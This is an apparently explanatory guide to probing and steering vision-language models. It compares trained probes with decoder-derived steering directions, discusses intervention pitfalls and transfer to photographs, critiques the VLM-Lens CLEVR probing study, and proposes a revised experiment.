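Steering adds a direction to the activations to make the model give a chosen answer. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* compared two ways of finding such directions for objects in photographs. One was to train an ordinary linear probe. The other was to calculate how a small change in the object's image tokens would affect the language model's score for each answer word, and average the results over a few pictures. Both used 16 examples per class.

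| Method | Object name, read | Object name, steered | Colour, read | Colour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 86.8% | 9.7% | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Directions from the language model | 78.7% | 43.8% | 72.5% | 83.5% |

The "read" columns give accuracy in choosing among four classes. The "steered" columns show how often the model gave the intended answer after the edit. The trained probe was better at reading object names but rarely changed the model's answer. With 256 examples per class, its steering success rate for names was even lower, at 5.0%. High accuracy at reading a property is therefore a poor guide to whether the model responds to the probe's direction.

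The paper also checked for side effects. At edit strengths where each method changed a yes/no attribute 40% of the time, the trained probe's directions also changed the model's name for the object in 16.8% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the directions from the language model. If an edit meant to change a cylinder's colour also makes the model call it a cube, the changed colour answer is weak evidence that the model uses a separate colour direction.

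### What can go wrong with an intervention

A strong edit can produce activations that never occur naturally. In the table above, the added vector was as long as the average of the object's image tokens. Theodoridis and colleagues tried several strengths for each picture and counted a success if any of them had the intended effect without making the rest of the description inaccurate. Adding the blinker direction to InternVL3.5 switched the side in its description in 26 of 31 usable cases, even though its answers to the direct blinker question were at chance. A direction can therefore control the output when added at high enough strength, even if the model doesn't answer correctly without the edit. Reporting the strength relative to the usual difference between left-blinker and right-blinker activations would make such results easier to judge.

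Steering can also fail for a property that is easy to read. Probing showed that DriveFusionQA encodes the number of pedestrians well, but steering that number from one to two succeeded in only 3 of 38 usable cases. The researchers suggest that training for driving may have weakened this information's effect on the output, but note that they did not test every way of steering.

The choice of layer matters too. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* took the positions where probes scored above chance and replaced their activations with an average activation. As a control, it did the same at an equal number of random positions. The table shows how much lower Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a node's shape was after the first replacement than after the control.

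| Where the activations were replaced | Difference from control, in points |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 14 | −46.7 |
| Vision encoder, layer 27 | −55.7 |
| Language model, layer 0 | −52.0 |
| Language model, layer 18 | −10.4 |
| Language model, layer 35 | 0.0 |

Probe accuracy at the image tokens changed little across the language model's layers, so a probe could still read the shape at layer 35. But replacing the activations there had no effect, presumably because the information had already reached later positions. Testing only layer 35 would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use the shape information in its image tokens.

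Replacing whole activations removes all the information at those positions, not just the shape. Replacing the target's patches could therefore lower accuracy on any question about the object more than replacing random positions, which are often blank background. Asking about another property of the same object, such as its colour, would be a useful additional control. If accuracy falls as much on colour as on shape, the result shows that the patches matter but doesn't isolate the shape information.

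An intervention can't lower accuracy that is already at chance, so this one could not test whether the model uses arrow direction. The paper gives the same explanation for the questions about whether an arrow exists. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered 81.2% of those questions correctly. Replacing the selected positions lowered its accuracy by at most 2.5 points more than the control did, so the model may have relied on information spread over other positions.

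For counting arrows, the probes beat chance almost everywhere, so the main and control interventions both replaced every patch. When the researchers replaced only the half of the patches with the highest probe accuracy, performance fell 14.9 to 21.7 points more than when they replaced random patches, except in the language model's final layer.

If a model stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may not change its answer. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence that the model does not use the information at the tested location, but the model may still use it elsewhere. The researcher can repeat the test by removing the information from several locations at once and comparing the result with a control intervention of the same size.

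### From rendered shapes to photographs

A result from synthetic images can carry over to photographs in two ways. The original probe may work on photographs without further training, or a new probe trained on photographs may show the same pattern across layers and properties. The first is stronger evidence that the model encodes the property the same way in both kinds of image.

Theodoridis and colleagues' test on real street photographs is an example of the first. Depending on the model, their probes detected pedestrians correctly in 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 photographs and counted them correctly in 61.5% to 90.4% of 52. The counting sample is small, so the lowest counting score has a 95% interval of about 13 points either side. Separate detection results for photographs with and without pedestrians would help, because a probe biased towards answering "present" would score well if most of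 the photographs contained pedestrians.

Success with pedestrians doesn't show that other properties transfer. The researchers could not automatically find matching photographs for most of their tasks. They also caution that the simulator's textures and materials are simpler than real ones. Zhou's construction-site probe fell almost to chance on unedited photographs, so the loss can be large.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* repeated its experiments on flowcharts, with new probes and more realistic layouts and text. All the tested properties were again readable above chance, and replacing activations at positions where the node's colour was readable lowered accuracy on colour by up to 76.8 points more than the control did. The model's answers transferred less evenly, with accuracy on whether an arrow exists falling from 81.2% to 53.0%. These flowcharts were also generated by a program,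 so they only partly test whether the results hold for diagrams made by people.

Fedzechkina and colleagues, for example, trained new probes on photographs when they repeated their CLEVR study on MSCOCO. Results from such probes need new baselines that account for the correlations in real scenes.

A model that does poorly on rendered shapes won't necessarily do worse on photographs. A VLM's training data may include many more photographs of cars than plain drawings of pentagons, and familiarity could outweigh the complexity of the scene. To test transfer for colour, the researcher can collect photographs with labelled objects, balance the colours within each kind of object, apply the original probe unchanged, and train a second probe on separate photographs. As with held-out combinations of attributes, if only the second probe succeeds, the colour is readable from the activations but the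 original probe's rule doesn't transfer, possibly just because the activations differ in scale.

### Wording the result

A report should name the layer, the position, the kind of probe and the kind of image. It should say that the model "uses" information only when the result comes from an intervention. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The probe beats its baselines | "On new CLEVR-style scenes, a linear probe recovers the target's colour from layer 18 at the last prompt position with 84% accuracy, against 14% for the best baseline." |
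| The probe scores no better than its baselines | "Linear probes trained on 3,000 scenes did not recover the colour at the tested layers and positions. It may be present elsewhere or in a non-linear form." |
| The probe succeeds but the answers are near chance | "The colour is linearly readable where the reply begins, but the model does not name it reliably with this prompt." |
| Swapping activations changes the answer | "Replacing the cylinder's activations at layer 10 with those from the red scene changed the answer to 'red' in 71% of scenes, against 2% for control patches. The answer therefore depends on information at those patches that changes with the cylinder's colour." |
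| Removing the probed directions has no effect | "Removing these directions at layer 18 affected the answers no more than removing random ones. The test found no evidence that the model uses them to answer the colour question." |
| The original probe works on some photographs | "Without retraining, the probe scored 62% on 500 colour-balanced photographs, against 91% on rendered scenes, so the rule it learned transfers only in part." |

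## A published study of six question sets, checked step by step

The CLEVR study by Sheta and colleagues includes most of the steps covered so far, from sorting questions by attribute to comparing a probe with a control. They presented it in November 2025 in the system demonstrations at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, mainly to show what their new toolkit, VLM-Lens, could do. The study is a small demonstration rather than a full investigation of the models, and they describe it as one of "two simple analytical experiments".

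### The toolkit and the experiment

VLM-Lens records activations from 16 base VLMs and more than 30 variants. The user writes a configuration file that names the model, images, prompt and layers. The software then runs the model and saves the activations in a database. According to the repository page, compling-wat's *VLM-Lens*, the database also stores each item's image path, prompt and label, and the user can keep every token's vector or only the mean or maximum across tokens.

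The probing experiment had six steps:

1. Sort CLEVR questions into six sets: colour, material, number, shape, size and boolean (yes/no).
2. Use 80% of each set for training and 20% for testing.
3. Give each of eight VLMs the image and the question, and average the activations over all input tokens at the middle layer and the last layer.
4. Try 27 training settings (three learning rates, three training lengths and three batch sizes) with five-fold cross-validation.
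5. With the best setting, train one perceptron with 512 hidden units on the true labels and another on shuffled labels.
6. Compare the two accuracies with a Z-test, which checks whether the difference between two proportions is larger than chance would explain.

According to the appendix, the activations come from the normalisation step after attention. In models built like Llama, this step is in the middle of a layer, so the "last layer" activations leave out the second half of that layer's computation.

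The probes were almost perfect on many of the sets for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, especially at the last layer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the true-label probe did only slightly better than the shuffled-label one, though most of the differences were statistically significant. Colour was the most consistent attribute, and its probes beat the control at both layers in all eight models. Sheta and colleagues also report that Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL did well on material, number and shape, which they consider harder.

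### What the six sets measure

The sets group questions only by the kind of answer, but CLEVR questions also vary in how many operations their programs contain. The random sample that Johnson and colleagues print includes programs of 6 to 19 operations. This makes scores for different sets hard to compare.

The six sample questions in the paper are all about one picture, and together they show how little some require. CLEVR uses "the" only when a description fits exactly one object, so we can work out part of the scene from the questions. The only brown object is a large metal cube, and the only small cylinder is green and metal. To the right of that cylinder is a large green metal one.

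The colour question, about the small cylinder and the big brown thing, includes an unnecessary comparison of materials. Both cylinders are green, so a model that picked the wrong one would still answer correctly.

In the material question, copying "metal" from the description of the small cylinder would give the right answer. These are single examples, but they show that the answer's attribute alone does not reliably indicate what a question tests.

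### Wording and shared images

Sheta and colleagues report no question-only baseline. This matters little for colour questions, where Johnson and colleagues' question-only classifier scored at chance, but more for number and existence questions, where the classifier scored 42% and 60%. The shuffled-label control can't replace that baseline. It also doesn't measure memorisation, although Sheta and colleagues, citing Hewitt and Liang, take a result no better than the control as a sign that the probe is memorising spurious patterns.

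Neither the paper nor the repository page states whether the 80/20 split keeps all the questions about an image together. The public data give some idea of how much this could matter. The group's Hugging Face account, compling, lists a dataset called CLEVR_categories with about 150,000 rows. The Computation, Language, Intelligence, and Grounding Laboratory at the University of Waterloo earlier listed a dataset of the same size under the name CLEVR_val_categories. This is probably CLEVR's validation set, which has 149,991 questions about 15,000 images (Johnson et al.).

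If so, the colour set has about 13,500 questions, and a random split would put about 2,700 of them in the test data. Roughly half of those would share an image with a training question.

Sharing images can't explain an almost perfect colour score, though. If a probe scored a hypothetical 95% and answered every question about a shared image from memory, it would still need to get about 90% of the other half, the questions about new images, right. This argument is weaker for sets with more questions per image, because fewer of their test questions would be about new images. It also doesn't apply to small margins like LLaVA's, which a little memorisation could produce.

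### Why LLaVA's low scores are hard to interpret

Averaging over all tokens gives the question less weight in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in Qwen2-VL, which may contribute to the small margins that Sheta and colleagues take as a sign of LLaVA's "weaker competence". LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for any picture, while Qwen2-VL uses about one for every 28 × 28 pixels, or around 187 for a CLEVR image of 480 × 320 pixels at default settings. A question of 20 tokens would therefore make up about 3% of LLaVA's average and 10% of Qwen's.

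If the image comes first, LLaVA may compute the answer at the question tokens as well as Qwen does and still get a lower probe score, because the average gives those positions a third of the weight.

LLaVA-1.5 also requires a square image, and the paper doesn't specify how the software makes one. If the software scales the image to the right height and crops the sides, it removes a sixth of the picture from each side, along with some target objects.

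LLaVA looks better in Sheta and colleagues' other experiment. They made pictures of colour words, such as "white" printed in yellow on a blue background, and compared the model's activations with its activations for sample pictures of each colour. The activations reflected the word, the font colour and, most clearly, the background colour. LLaVA therefore does encode colours, at least when they cover a large part of the picture.

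A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes a related case in which LLaVA-1.5-7B tends to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in a picture, although its internal state seems to encode the absence. The model uses the same evidence to answer almost perfectly when the question offers a choice, such as "is this a lamp or a dog?" The post is informal, but it's another reason not to judge this model's competence from one measurement.

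The paper concludes more broadly that many of the models "still fail on simple synthetic data". A low probe score isn't a failure by the model, and the experiment's results don't include the models' own answers to the questions.

### Colour's advantage and the 96 tests

Colour can exceed its control by a wider margin than most attributes can. Its control should score about 12.5%, so the largest possible margin is 87.5 points, compared with 50 for material and size. Suppose, for illustration, that colour scores 60% and material 80%. Colour has the larger margin, 47.5 points against 30, but on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, colour scores 0.54 and material 0.60.

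Results on photographs give some reason to doubt that colour is generally the easiest attribute. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* reports linear-probe accuracies of 44% to 63% for colour and 54% to 67% for material in four newer VLMs, with material ahead in every model. These results don't contradict the CLEVR study, because the pictures, labels and probes all differ.

Eight models, two layers and six sets make 96 comparisons with the control. If none of the probes had found anything, about five would still have passed at the 5% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0005, below the paper's strictest significance level of 0.001. The almost perfect results would easily pass. For LLaVA, a colour probe tested on 2,700 questions needs to beat the control by only about 1.8 points to pass the uncorrected test, so the size of the margin matters more than its significance.

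The tests also compare each probe only with its own control, so they don't test whether colour is easier to read than shape, or whether Qwen2-VL encodes more than LLaVA.

### Faults, missing details and surviving conclusions

The first five rows of the table list problems that the paper confirms. The other rows list details that it doesn't report, some of which may have been handled correctly.

| Issue | Status | Results most affected |
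|---|---|---|
| Questions in one set require different amounts of reasoning | Confirmed | Comparisons between attributes |
| Shuffled labels serve as the test for memorisation | Confirmed | All results near the control |
| The average covers all tokens, whose number varies by model | Confirmed | Comparisons between models |
| Low probe scores count as failures by the models | Confirmed | The paper's general conclusion |
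| The main text says accuracy decided the training settings, but the appendix says validation loss | Confirmed | Probably none seriously |
| A question-only baseline | Not reported | Number and boolean |
| Whether training and test questions share images | Not reported | Small margins, and sets with many questions per image |
| The number of items and mix of answers in each set | Not reported | Number |
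| Correction for 96 tests | Not reported | Results that barely pass |
| How the software resized or cropped the pictures | Not reported | LLaVA and other models with square inputs |
| Whether the models had trained on CLEVR | Not reported | Comparisons between models |

The choice of probe also limits the claim. Sheta and colleagues picked 512 hidden units because that size performed best in small trials. With activations of 4,096 numbers and eight possible colours, a perceptron with one hidden layer of that size has about 2.1 million parameters, 64 times as many as a linear probe. (The sample configuration in the toolkit's guide, VLM-Lens' *Probe Implementation*, has two layers of the same width.) A probe this flexible may itself do part of the matching between the question and the scene.

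The checks support a modest version of the positive results for Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o, which is that a perceptron can recover the answers to many CLEVR questions from their averaged activations. Neither the wording of the questions nor a bias towards common answers plausibly explains the scores on the sets where they were almost perfect. The colour result shows that probes beat shuffled labels in every model, but not that colour is the most salient attribute. The checks don't support the claim about LLaVA's competence.

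### A revised experiment

The revised version keeps the attributes and the contrast between Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and adds a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It drops the boolean question set because that set's label is only the model's expected reply.

The other change is to render new scenes in which the overall mix of objects gives no clue to the target's shape, material or size. Each scene has six objects: two cubes, two spheres and two cylinders. Three are metal and three rubber, three are large and three small, and all six have different colours. One object is the target, and no other object has the same combination of size, material and shape.

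Each of CLEVR's 96 object types is the target in 125 scenes, for a total of 12,000. Four attribute sets use these same scenes and differ only in the prompt.

| Set | Sample prompt | Classes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "Is there a small metal cylinder in the image?" | 8 | 16.7% |
| Shape | "Is there a small green metal object in the image?" | 3 | 33.3% |
| Material | "Is there a small green cylinder in the image?" | 2 | 50% |
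| Size | "Is there a green metal cylinder in the image?" | 2 | 50% |
| Number | "Are there fewer than ten red things in the image?" | 5 (0 to 4) | 20% |

Every attribute prompt names three attributes and leaves out the one under test. The correct reply is always "yes", so it can't reveal the label. The wording can't reveal the label either, because the 96 types are equally common. The baseline for colour is one in six because a probe could detect the six colours present and pick one at random. If the probe also matched the shape in the prompt, it would have two candidates left and score 50%. Only a colour score above 50% therefore shows that the activations distinguish the target from the other object of the same shape.

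The number set needs another 12,000 scenes, also with six objects each. Every scene has exactly three colours, so the number of colours can't be used to predict the count. For each of the eight colours in the prompt, each count from 0 to 4 occurs in 300 scenes.

The remaining specifications apply to all five sets:

- **Pictures.** Render square images, so that no model's software has to crop the sides, and require the target to be fully visible.
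- **Partition.** Use 7,680 scenes for training, 1,440 for validation and 2,880 for testing in each group of 12,000. Divide them by scene identifier, with the target types or the combinations of colour and count equally common in each part. All prompts about a scene stay together, and so do all edited versions of it.
- **Activations.** Put the image before the prompt. At the output of every language-model layer, save the vector at the last prompt position, the mean over the target's patches and the mean over all tokens. The last of these allows a comparison with the original study. In the number set, save only the first and third.
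- **Probes.** Use a linear probe at the last prompt position for the main result, and choose its layer and weight penalty on the validation scenes. Report perceptrons with 10 and 512 hidden units beside it.
- **Controls.** Train a question-only classifier, then run the five controls from the minimum set, with the within-template shuffle grouped by exact wording. In the number set, replace the 96-type task with one that gives each combination of colour and count a fixed random label.
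- **Repetition.** Train every probe with five random seeds and resample whole scenes to calculate the intervals.

Five sets and three models make 15 planned tests. With a Bonferroni correction and 2,880 test scenes, a score must beat a fixed baseline by about 2.0 points for colour and 2.7 for material or size to be statistically significant.

The computing time is moderate. VLM-Lens took 1,497 seconds to run Qwen2-VL on 2,690 photographs with one A40 graphics card. At that speed, the 60,000 combinations of scene and prompt would take a little over nine hours. The public sample set, Hugging Face's *vlm-lens-example*, is less convenient for this kind of work because it has only an identifier, prompt, label and image for each item. A researcher reusing CLEVR's questions has to match them to the original files, which, according to Hugging Face's *CLEVR sample 500*, also record programs and question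 families.

Two extra tests check for the remaining shortcuts. For 500 test scenes, the researcher renders a second version in which the target swaps colours with the other object of the same shape. A colour probe that can't tell the two objects apart will be right at most once per pair of scenes. For number, the researcher renders 500 scenes with one large object in the named colour and 500 with four small ones that together cover about the same area.

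### Answers and interventions

The researcher also asks the models direct questions about the test scenes, such as "What colour is the small metal cylinder?", with the possible answers listed in random order. The researcher should report results separately for each correct answer, because a model may favour one of them. Rizzoli and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it gives an answer with the share of that answer's items it gets right. On flat shapes, LLaVA-NeXT 7B had an F1 of 67% for "glossy" and 1% for "matte", about what a model would get by almost always answering "glossy". A probe on the same items could show whether the model had still encoded the difference.

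To test whether a model uses the colour, the researcher replaces the activations at the target's patches with those from a copy of the scene in which only the target's colour differs. The test uses 300 such pairs of scenes for which the model answers both colour questions correctly. The researcher chooses the layer using a separate sample of pairs.

Juanico and Atienza warn in *FLIP* that an intervention can change a model's behaviour by making its output unstable or worse, so a changed answer isn't enough by itself. The answer should change to the copy's colour, and the answer to a question about the target's material should stay the same. VLM-Lens doesn't directly support such interventions. *Spectra* (2026) presents a later toolkit for interpretability experiments on several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, but doesn't list Qwen2-VL.

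All figures in the next table are invented to show what a convincing result would look like.

| Claim | Result that would support it | What a failure would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations at the last prompt position carry the target's colour | The linear probe scores 72%, the best control scores 18%, and the probe is right on both versions of 65% of the swapped scenes | The colour may be readable at the target's patches, or only by a perceptron |
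| Colour is easier to read than material | On the scale from chance to perfect, colour scores 0.68 and material 0.48, and the interval for the difference excludes zero | The two may be equally readable, or the test may be too small to separate them |
| The activations carry the number of red things | The linear probe scores 70%, and it usually predicts 1 for one large object and 4 for four small ones | The probe may have learned total area, even if the model encodes number |
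| Colour is less readable in LLaVA-1.5 than in Qwen2-VL | LLaVA scores 20 points lower at the last position and 15 points lower at the target's patches | If only the last position differs, LLaVA may encode the colour but not carry it forward |
| The model uses the colour at the target's patches | The answer changes to the copy's colour in 70% of pairs, against 2% for control patches, and the material answer stays the same in 97% | The model may already have copied the colour to other positions |
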